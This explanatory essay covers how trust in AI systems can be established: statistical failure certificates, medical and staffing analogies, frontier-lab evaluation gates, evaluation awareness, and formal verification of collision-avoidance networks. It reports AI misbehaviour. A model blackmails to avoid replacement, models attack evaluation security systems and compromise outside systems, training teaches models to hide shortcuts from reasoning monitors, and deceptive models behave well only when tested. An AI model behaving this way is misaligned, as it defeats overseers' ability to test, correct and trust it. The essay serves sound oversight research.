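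Confidence can also build up in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work on self-driving cars in which operators start with a small deployment, use its clean record to predict safe operation for a limited period, and expand as the prediction improves. This suits the software team better than a single verdict because the team only has to justify the next few weeks of operation each time.

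### A certificate for a black box

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators certify AI systems statistically, without access to their internals. It criticizes laws such as the EU's AI Act for requiring high-risk systems to be acceptably safe without defining acceptable safety numerically.

Under their scheme, a public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances the system must withstand, ε. For a car's camera, ε might cover glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. The developer then has to show that the failure rate within that range is below δ, using two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA.

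RoMA starts from one input that the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies. It records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and rescales them if they do not. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure, which lets it estimate the rate of failures too rare to have appeared in the sample. gRoMA repeats the procedure for many inputs of one category, such as images of pedestrians, and averages the results. A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the margin of error on the average.

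The tools have done well where researchers could check them. On 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, RoMA came within 1% of the exact answer in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. Language models are harder because the scores often fail the check for a normal distribution when testers simulate typing errors, and the formal guarantee then no longer applies. In one such test, RoMA still estimated 94.44% where the true figure was 94.61%. That 0.17-point error is small for a rate near 94%, but it is more than a million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion.

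One in a billion is nonetheless the target that Levy and Perl choose for their main example, an automatic braking system. They present it as a proof of concept and report no measurements from a real one. They say that a developer can work out the required sample size in advance from Hoeffding's inequality. For this target at 99% confidence, it comes to

*n* = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

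At a million images a second, the test would last about 73,000 years. Simply counting failures would take only 4.6 billion images without a failure, because Hoeffding's inequality requires far more images than necessary when failures are rare. The example also compares a limit per hour of operation with a probability per image. A camera taking ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so the limit per image would have to be thousands of times stricter. Because the procedure starts from images that the network already classifies correctly, it does not count pedestrians that the network misses without any disturbance.

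Levy and Perl also acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow region where the network fails badly, and that the certificate covers neither deliberate attacks nor conditions outside ε. The scheme looks usable for modest targets on image classifiers. Its first stage is probably the more valuable one, since it makes an authority state publicly, before anyone sees the results, how much failure it will accept. No major jurisdiction has yet done this for high-risk AI.

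### When trials stop resembling use

All of these methods assume that the trials resemble actual use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops statistical certificates for agents attempting dangerous multi-step tasks, warns that audits do not test this assumption and that the certified limits can change substantially when it fails.

An agent's failure rate can rise without any change to the agent if its mix of tasks changes. Suppose the coding agent never fails on ordinary changes but ruins one in 500 changes to the structure of the database. If such changes make up 1% of its work, it fails on average once in 50,000 tasks and has an 82% chance of completing 10,000 without a failure. Encouraged by that record, the team gives it more database work. Once these changes reach 20% of the total, the agent fails on average once in 2,500 tasks, which is worse than the bound its clean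 record supported.

The team's existing record has a similar defect because it comes from a period when maintainers had to approve each change, so the bad changes they rejected never reached customers. To learn anything about how the agent would perform if it merged changes unattended, the team would have to count every change it proposed, including the rejected ones.

A record can also be too short to include the situation that matters. If a dangerous situation arises once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of 10,000 has a 90% chance of missing it. An agent that then does 1,000 tasks a day will meet it about once every 100 days. The rule of three still holds, since even an agent that always failed in that situation would have a failure rate well within the bound. But the bound weights all tasks equally, and the rare ones may include those where a failure would do the most harm.

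Testers can estimate the chance that the next session will bring a new kind of failure. A classic method, due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, does this by counting the kinds that have appeared exactly once. If 12 kinds have each appeared once in 10,000 sessions, the chance is about 12 in 10,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) builds on this idea to derive an upper bound on that chance, which remains valid however often testers look at the results and whenever they decide to stop. On records of real coding-agent sessions, the new bound was substantially tighter than older ones. A team can use the bound to decide whether to keep testing, but not to predict how bad the next new failure will be.

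The worst case is the deceptive model that Hubinger worries about, which behaves well because it is on trial. Bayes' rule shows why a longer trial does not help. The odds that a model is deceptive, after a clean record, are

prior odds × P(clean record if deceptive) / P(clean record if honest)

If a deceptive model would behave perfectly until it saw its chance, it would be almost as certain as a trustworthy model to produce a good record. The record therefore barely changes the odds that the model is deceptive, even after ten million tasks. The model need not be especially clever, since it only needs a reliable sign that it is being tested. Researchers study the ability to recognize tests under the name "evaluation awareness". Statistical testing was designed for faults that appear at random. RoMA's designers say that their method follows aviation practice in treating failures as random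 and does not try to measure malice.

### The case from medicine

The philosopher Alex London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine routinely relies on treatments nobody fully understands, and is right to. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of why it works. In both cases they had evidence that patients got better.

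London also thinks that explanations can mislead. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, and treatments that made sense in theory have harmed people. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so doctors gave patients drugs that suppress them. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, patients who took either of two such drugs died more than twice as often as those who took a placebo.

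He would have regulators restrict each system to the specific tasks on which somebody has validated it, rather than treat a good record as justifying any use. That is reasonable for a program that reads one kind of scan, but it would rule out most of the uses that make a general-purpose agent attractive. Drugs are also easier to study than agents. Aspirin will be chemically the same next year, while a developer may replace the model behind an agent several times a year. A model may also be able to detect that it is being tested, which a drug cannot do.

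In medicine, knowing how a drug works matters most when doctors face cases that the trials didn't cover. For example, the same liver enzyme breaks down many drugs. Because pharmacologists know this, they can warn against combining one of those drugs with another that blocks the enzyme, even if nobody has tested that pair. Requiring understanding of an AI model means requiring this kind of knowledge about it.

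The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) disagrees with London about high-stakes decisions, though she shares his distrust of explanations of black boxes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she argues that an explanation added afterwards must be wrong in places, since a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself. She recommends using models that people can read instead. Courts in the United States have used a proprietary program called COMPAS to predict reoffending. Rudin describes a model made of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. She thinks there is usually no real trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for data like this, which is organised in meaningful columns.

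A team could apply Rudin's remedy to the decision about which of the coding agent's changes a person must review, though not to the agent itself, since nobody has a three-rule model that writes software. The team could replace a predicted risk score like RADAR's with a short list of rules, and everyone could then see what the agent is allowed to merge.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam take a third position in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They doubt that current explanations help a doctor decide whether to trust a particular output. A program that finds pneumonia on an X-ray may highlight the part of the lung that influenced it. The doctor still doesn't know whether the program responded to the disease or to something irrelevant in the same place, and people tend to assume that it relied on what they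 would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues prefer thorough testing on varied groups of patients, and would keep explanation methods for developers looking for faults.

This is a good argument against accepting an explanation just because it sounds plausible. But an understanding requirement should demand explanations that have successfully predicted behaviour in new cases, and the argument does not count against those. The three positions are closer than their titles suggest, because all three require evidence that the system works, however persuasive the explanation. They differ on how to handle failures that no feasible trial would reveal. London's answer is to restrict the system to tasks where its record applies. This seems right when failures are frequent enough to measure and mild enough to survive. It is much weaker for an agent with broad authority, because the validated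 tasks would cover so little of what the agent might do.

### The comparison with human staff

People trust surgeons and pilots without examining their brains, so it can seem unfair to ask for more from a model. In medicine, trainees earn that trust under supervision, one activity at a time. In 2005 the medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed that supervisors should decide how far they trust a trainee with each professional activity. In the scale that grew out of this, trainees first only observe, then act with a supervisor in the room, then with one within call, then alone, and finally supervise others. A trainee may be trusted to insert a drip alone but still need a supervisor in the room for a spinal tap.

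This is close to what the software team needs, and it requires no neuroscience. But it rests on more than the record. A trainee who has done 100 procedures without a serious complication has, by the rule of three, shown only that the complication rate is probably below 3%. No hospital would accept a 3% rate for most procedures. Supervisors can conclude more because they have a strong prior. They have the same kind of mind as the trainee, and the mistakes of millions of earlier doctors are well known. They also question trainees about their reasoning and watch whether they admit errors and call for help in time.

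Much of this is missing for an AI agent. A new model has few predecessors and may differ from them in ways nobody has identified. Its abilities can be uneven in ways a doctor's rarely are, so success on hard tasks is weaker evidence of competence on easier ones. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could not reliably tell when a task was beyond them, an ability that supervisors look for early in a trainee. Every copy of a model also has the same flaws, whereas a careless surgeon harms only their own patients.

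Organisations also keep checking people they already trust. Shajari points out that a trusted employee works under supervision and professional duties, and stands to lose a job or a reputation. An employee who is able and formally permitted to do something may still hold back because it would be wrong in the circumstances. Some of these checks carry over to software. A rule that no employee may approve their own payment can become a rule that a second party must approve an agent's merge. But an agent has no career to lose, and a company cannot assume the agent will hold back when its permissions are too broad.

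The comparison partly favors software. A team can run an agent through the same emergency a thousand times, with small variations, and log everything it does, which no hospital can do with a surgeon. A good record can also mislead us about people, as when an employee embezzles after 20 spotless years. Banks respond by splitting control of large payments between two people, even when both have excellent records, and the US military likewise requires two officers to launch a nuclear missile.

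## Gates built on evaluations

A clean record is weak evidence about a danger that hasn't yet had a chance to appear, and a new model has no record at all. AI developers therefore test new models for particular dangers and take the results into account. An evaluation gate is a rule that makes deployment or added safeguards depend on such results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies. Nine of them set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would need stronger protection, but only seven commit to testing that brings out the model's full capabilities.

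### The steps of a gate

The procedure in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes down to five steps.

1. Name a threat. Staff work out how a model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by undermining people's control over it.
2. Set a capability threshold. For each threat, they define the least a model would have to be able to do to cause the harm. The highest threshold for AI research is a model that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.
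3. Test with strong elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do. Testers give it the tools, computing time and other help that users will probably build around it.
4. Compare the results with the threshold. Google sets a lower alert threshold as well, to catch a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.
5. Add safeguards or hold back. If the model has reached the critical level, staff add protections, estimate the remaining risk and write a safety case. A governance body then decides whether that risk is acceptable.

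The comparison in step 4 takes judgement, and Google expects its assessments to be partly subjective. If a model sets off an alert but staff still consider it far from the critical level, they may move the alert threshold. Anthropic tried to be more exact in its early policy, which specified how much computing power testers should use for elicitation and required a sixfold buffer between a model and the next threshold. In October 2024 the company dropped both figures because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

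### A gate in use

In August 2026 OpenAI applied its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to a new model, GPT-6 Astra. The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

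On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of writing working attacks for known flaws, but its training data might have contained some of the answers. OpenAI therefore built a second test set from 20 serious flaws disclosed that summer. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws in the process. In tests led by experts, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level.

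OpenAI had already slowed down by then. Some weeks earlier, its agents had compromised an outside party's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training while staff strengthened the research environments. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but initially restricted the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

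So the gate took up OpenAI's time and limited who could use the model for what. It did not stop the model's release, because reaching even the highest threshold only changes which safeguards OpenAI must have in place.

### What each policy holds back

A gate can apply to a model's public release, to its use inside the company, or to further training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, differs most from the other two.

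| Policy | Public release | Use inside the company | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Safeguards first, from High | Safeguards first, from Critical | Safeguards first, from Critical |
| Google, version 3.1 | Safeguards first, once a model reaches a threshold | Safeguards first, but only for high-risk uses and only for AI research and loss-of-control thresholds | Security for the model's weights only |
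| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Published risk analysis, then executives decide | Published risk analysis for the riskiest models | Delay promised only in certain competitive situations |

Anthropic's current policy separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that any developer whose model crosses a threshold make a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone. Its firmest commitments are to publish a risk report every three to six months and to explain there why the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and one designated officer decide whether the assessment is good enough. Anthropic promises to delay development if it clearly leads the field and cannot make the strong argument. It also promises to delay if all its strongest competitors can make that argument and it cannot yet match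 their protections.

Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. That may be right, but it weakens the gate, since no test result by itself obliges the company to stop. Google makes a similar allowance for misuse. It may conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if another company's public model is just as capable and less protected. A model can therefore pass because its release would add little to existing risk, but that doesn't show it can be trusted with passwords.

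The Hugging Face incident is a reason to care about the middle column of the table. The harm happened during an internal test, before a gate on release would have applied. OpenAI's later tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the harm.

None of the three companies requires that anyone be able to explain a model before it is given authority. Anthropic mentions interpretability only briefly, as one part of the assessments it plans for models that can automate research, and it has dropped an interpretability condition that an earlier version contained. Google considers what a model tends to do but does not require anyone to know why. OpenAI runs detectors on its models' internal activity during training and testing, and these can raise useful alarms even if nobody knows why the activity arises.

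The gates also concern catastrophes, so they do little to help the software team decide how much authority to give its agent. Under Google's framework, a model that reaches no threshold is acceptable for deployment, however much authority a customer then gives it. The team would need a small gate of its own. It could choose one threat, such as the agent merging a change that destroys customer records, and ask the agent to write such a change in a copy of the codebase. A capable coding agent will probably succeed. The team then can't assume that the agent is unable to cause this harm, so it has to rely on safeguards or on the agent not being inclined to cause it.

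### What the law adds

Governments have begun to write gates into law. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. These tiers must refer to capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains their thresholds.

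Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). If a company's documents leave its compliance in doubt, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk of large-scale harm, it may evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the company to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's sale, or have the company withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

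With these powers, the regulator no longer has to take a company's test results on trust. But the Commission's testers will have the same trouble drawing conclusions from test results as the company's testers do, and the Act does not require a developer to show why its model behaves as it does.

### What a pass supports

Passing an evaluation can support the conclusion that the model *cannot* do the dangerous thing or that it *would not*. These conclusions correspond to Hubinger's capability and alignment evaluations, and they require different assumptions.

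A finding that a model cannot do something depends on how much effort testers put into getting it to succeed. Suppose a model can complete a certain attack in 5% of attempts. Testers who let it try ten times have a 60% chance of seeing only failures, but an attacker who lets it try 100 times will almost certainly see it succeed. Better tools or further training could also raise the 5%. Google acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a capability than its own testers do, except for AI research, where it does not expect anyone to try much harder than Google itself. For AI research, Google can also check whether its own work has sped up, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole.

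An evaluator who concludes that a model cannot do something should therefore declare at least these assumptions:

- The tests cover every step that the threat requires, or a step without which it fails.
- The testers tried about as hard as anyone who will later have the model.
- The model did not hold back.
- New tools or training will not carry the model over the threshold before the next test.

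"Would not" depends on whether behaviour in the test carries over to use. The assumptions are harder to check:

- The test situations, including their temptations, resemble the ones the model will meet.
- The model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks somebody is testing it.
- There were enough tests to rule out a rate of misbehaviour that would matter.
- If the testers relied on the model's written reasoning, it reflects what the model actually did.

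Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control. This is good practice because readers can dispute an assumption without repeating the tests, and a company can see which changes should make it reconsider. For example, if the assessment assumes that a model has no internet access, the company should revisit its decision if it grants that access.

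### Testing before and after safeguards

It also matters whether testers examined the model with or without its safeguards. Google first assesses inherent risk, without safeguards, and then residual risk, with them in place. Both assessments are necessary. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may look incapable of fulfilling them, and someone who steals its weights may be able to remove the refusals. But an assessment without safeguards can greatly overstate the danger the finished product poses to the public.

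OpenAI published figures of both kinds for Astra. Its capability scores come from the less restricted version for people who defend computer systems, so they describe roughly what the model can do when it cooperates. Another test measured the protections through attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one past Astra. That is a reason for the further layers OpenAI adds, such as classifiers that screen conversations and a programme for finding abusive accounts.

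A third test examined what the model would do on its own. OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident into honeypots, tests that give a model an opportunity to misbehave and record whether it does. The safeguards could observe but not intervene. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task in 56% of the tests, while Astra did so in none.

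The 56% rate does not apply to normal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, where safeguards would step in and few users set tasks like these. Astra's zero was measured with safeguards off, so they can't explain it, and it is better evidence about the model than a zero with safeguards on would be. Like any clean record, it does not rule out a low rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions in use, and stops activity that looks unauthorised.

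### Models that recognise tests

Gates built on evaluations are less reliable if models can tell tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. The models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats, which is a particular concern for agent evaluations. Because the models were asked directly, the study does not show that they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

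In one well-known case, a model did behave differently depending on whether it thought it was being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a job at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and that it could use the executive's secret for blackmail. They asked it to consider first whether the situation was real. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the cases where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so whatever made the model think the scenario was real might also have made blackmail more likely.

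A rough calculation shows what such a difference could do to a gate. Let *a* be the share of tests that a model recognises, *s* its rate of misbehaviour when it thinks it is in a test, and *r* its rate when it thinks the situation is real. The testers then observe

*a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

If a model recognised 90% of tests and misbehaved at the two rates from the blackmail study, evaluators would see misbehaviour in about 11% of tests. The rate in use would be 55% if the model always believed that real situations were real. Those rates come from an extreme, invented scenario, so nobody should expect them from a coding agent. But the gap between the rate in tests and the rate in use widens as models get better at recognising tests, even if nothing else about them changes.

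Training can also widen the gap between how a model behaves in tests and how it behaves in use. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this reasoning reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore be confined to tests. The training may still have helped a great deal outside them, but these figures don't measure how much.

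*Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that recognising a test does not always make a model behave better, so testers cannot treat every result as a best case. Gemini sometimes took undesired actions after reasoning explicitly that its environment was contrived, and this reasoning sometimes made such actions more frequent. It tended to treat the environment as a puzzle to be solved by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences, rather than as a test of its alignment. A model that misbehaves in a test may therefore be acting as it would in a game.

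They should not dismiss such results, though, because a model that wrongly treats its actions as having no consequences can do as much damage as one that is trying to cause harm. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were also working on an evaluation, and the systems they compromised were real.

Evaluation awareness affects the two conclusions differently. A successful attack proves that a model is capable of it, whatever the model believed about the situation. A failure is weaker evidence, because a model that recognises the test might be holding back, though fine-tuning makes this harder for the reasons Hubinger gives. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon considers deliberate underperformance in its section on chemical and biological weapons. For "would not", neither result is conclusive, because a model may behave well out of caution in front of testers or behave badly because it treats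 the test as a game. Anthropic says in its policy that it expects to keep meeting its own standard on sabotage but does not guarantee that it will, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

### When written reasoning stops being evidence

Much of the evidence about what models believe comes from their chain of thought, the text they write as they work through a task. Developers also rely on it to catch misbehaviour in deployed models, as OpenAI does with Astra. The chain of thought is the closest most evaluators come to seeing why a model acted, but training can make it unreliable.

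*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone monitoring only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model to write about shortcuts less, which is not the same as taking fewer. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

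According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic also accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and it had made a similar mistake before. The effect on that model may have been smaller than in Google's run. But an evaluator who cites a model's reasoning should first find out whether training ever rewarded or penalised that reasoning, which usually only the developer knows.

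### How developers have responded

One response is to make tests more like real work. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes honeypots that use coding tasks in codebases from real alignment research. The task itself, rather than a flaw planted in the code, gives the model a chance to tamper with a safeguard, such as the program that monitors its reasoning. A model that was simply doing its job would have no reason to do this. Such tests have fewer artificial details for a model to recognise, and misbehaviour in them is harder to excuse as puzzle-solving. They still cover only the situations somebody thought to set up, and they might not catch the cautious deceptive model that worries Hubinger.

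Researchers have also tried to use a model's internals to correct for its awareness of being tested. Their results belong with the other evidence from model internals.

Independent evaluators are another response. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from within the company. The rules provide for a secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a way to settle publication disputes. Anthropic commits to outside review in fewer cases, mainly when a model can automate AI research and the public version of the risk report leaves out something important. Its reviewers must understand how evaluations can mislead and have no financial interest in the company.

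Outside evaluators have less reason than the company to want a model to pass. But if they only rerun the company's tests, a model that recognises those tests will mislead them just as easily. They could do better by working inside the company, where they may be able to find out how the company trained the model, whether a training penalty affected the model's written reasoning, and which results the company left out.

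The software team has an advantage over the large developers because it has to judge the agent on only one kind of work. It can let the agent merge changes every night into what looks like the live product, while a person holds them back until morning and reviews them. If the agent can't tell these trial nights from real ones, it should behave the same way on the first night that nobody holds the changes back. The trial would then be good evidence about ordinary nights, but not about situations it never included.

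## Proving what a control network will do

For some networks, engineers can cover the situations that a trial leaves out by using formal verification, which proves a property for every input in a stated range. This is the strictest standard an understanding requirement could set. It also addresses Hubinger's worry about a model that behaves well until it sees a secret cue. If the cue is within the range, the proof covers it, whether or not the network can recognise a test.

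### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1. Its two hidden units apply the ReLU function, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. The output *y* is the sum of the two units:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

Suppose an engineer has to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. A million random tests would turn up no violation, but they would not prove that none exists.

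The quickest method is to work out the range of each quantity in turn. The difference between the inputs lies between −1 and 1, so each hidden unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, and *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to settle whether *y* can exceed 1.5, because the method treats the hidden units as independent when at least one of them is always zero.

Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the second unit outputs zero, so *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₂ is larger, the first unit outputs zero, so *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. Every input falls into one of these cases, so *y* never exceeds 1.

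Each case is easy to check, because once the engineer knows which units are on, the network only adds and subtracts. But every ReLU unit can be on or off, so a network with *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 units, that is up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good tools avoid checking most of them, because they can often show that a unit stays on, or stays off, throughout the range.

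If someone supplies an input that breaks a property, anyone can confirm it by running the network once, but finding such an input can be very hard. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. The proof turns a standard type of logic puzzle into a network that can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve all these puzzles quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that any method can. The result concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify, but engineers can't count on a verifier finishing, and a slightly larger network may take far longer.

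### Why a collision table became 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks a nearby aircraft and either reports "clear of conflict" or advises a weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turn to the left or right. Its designers calculated the best advice in advance for a huge grid of situations and stored the results in a table.

The table was too big for the aircraft's computer. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that the raw results fill hundreds of gigabytes, and that the table for horizontal turns still exceeds two gigabytes after designers reduced it by a factor of about 180. A recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

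Engineers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. They used 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 weights. It takes in the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds, and scores each of the five possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. All 45 networks fit into less than three megabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) found that they performed as well as the table in simulation.

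But simulation could not test every situation. Engineers can check each entry in a table, but a network also computes answers for all the situations between those entries. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had ended badly, the rule of three would only give an upper bound of about two failures per million encounters.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, which searches for an input that violates a given property and proves the property if it rules out every case. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex uses separate variables for each ReLU unit's input and output, and temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function. It repairs these mismatches one by one and splits a unit into its on and off cases only after five repairs. Splitting about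 a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. On eight simple problems with a limit of four hours each, the best of the five tested solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

The researchers then tried ten properties that mattered for safety or consistency.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
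|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved on 41, no answer on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved on all | 8 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved on all | 3 hours |
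| Four properties, each requiring one particular advisory in one region | 1 each | All proved | 5 to 50 hours each |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The checks took about ten days of computing in total, not counting the five attempts that timed out. Christensen and colleagues credit Reluplex with proving all ten properties, but in Reluplex's own results only six held on every network checked.

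The violations had different causes. The 35 networks that gave "clear of conflict" the worst score were behaving acceptably. They were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder was far away, and the property had not allowed for this. The violation after "weak left" was a real fault, because the network's output did not match the table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. A proof applies only to the exact weights it was made for, so they would have to run the checks again after retraining.

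Even if all ten properties had held, they would not have shown that the aircraft avoids collisions. Each property concerns a single advisory, but avoiding a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft move between them. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that no proof yet covered every starting position. Other researchers have proved properties of whole encounters, but for simplified open-source versions of the system.

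### Matching the whole table

Christensen and colleagues set a more ambitious target, which is that the system should agree with the table everywhere on its grid. Their design, a safety net, lets the network make mistakes and stores the corrections. They built it in four steps:

1. They trained networks on every grid point in the table. They kept no separate test set, because the networks only had to memorise a finite list.
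2. They ran each network on every grid point and compared its advice with the table's.
3. They stored every point where the two disagreed, together with the right advice, in a table of corrections.
4. In use, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and looks there for a correction. It uses the network only if it finds none.

They tried this on simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance.

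| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points, all networks together | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network alone is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

With the corrections, both systems match the table at every grid point. They produce an output in well under a thousandth of a second on a workstation, and the aircraft needs only one a second. The guarantee requires no understanding of the networks. Even a bad network would pass with a larger table of corrections.

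The saving in memory is less convincing. The researchers compare their systems with the full ACAS X table, which would need four gibibytes, but the simplified tables are much smaller. Since the system needs only one advisory per grid point, a plain list with one byte for each would take about 2 megabytes for the horizontal system and 36 for the vertical one, less than either safety net. A more compact format would cut the vertical system to an estimated 20 MiB. The full ACAS Xu would have over a billion grid points in each of its parts, and nobody has yet shown how many corrections it would need.

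The guarantee also covers only the grid points. Between them, the safety net and the original tables may give different advice, because the tables blend the values of neighbouring points while the safety net rounds to the nearest one. An earlier safety net, from 2021, came with a proof of agreement throughout the regions between grid points, but only at a single time value and a single pair of speeds. A system that matches the table perfectly will also reproduce any mistakes in it.

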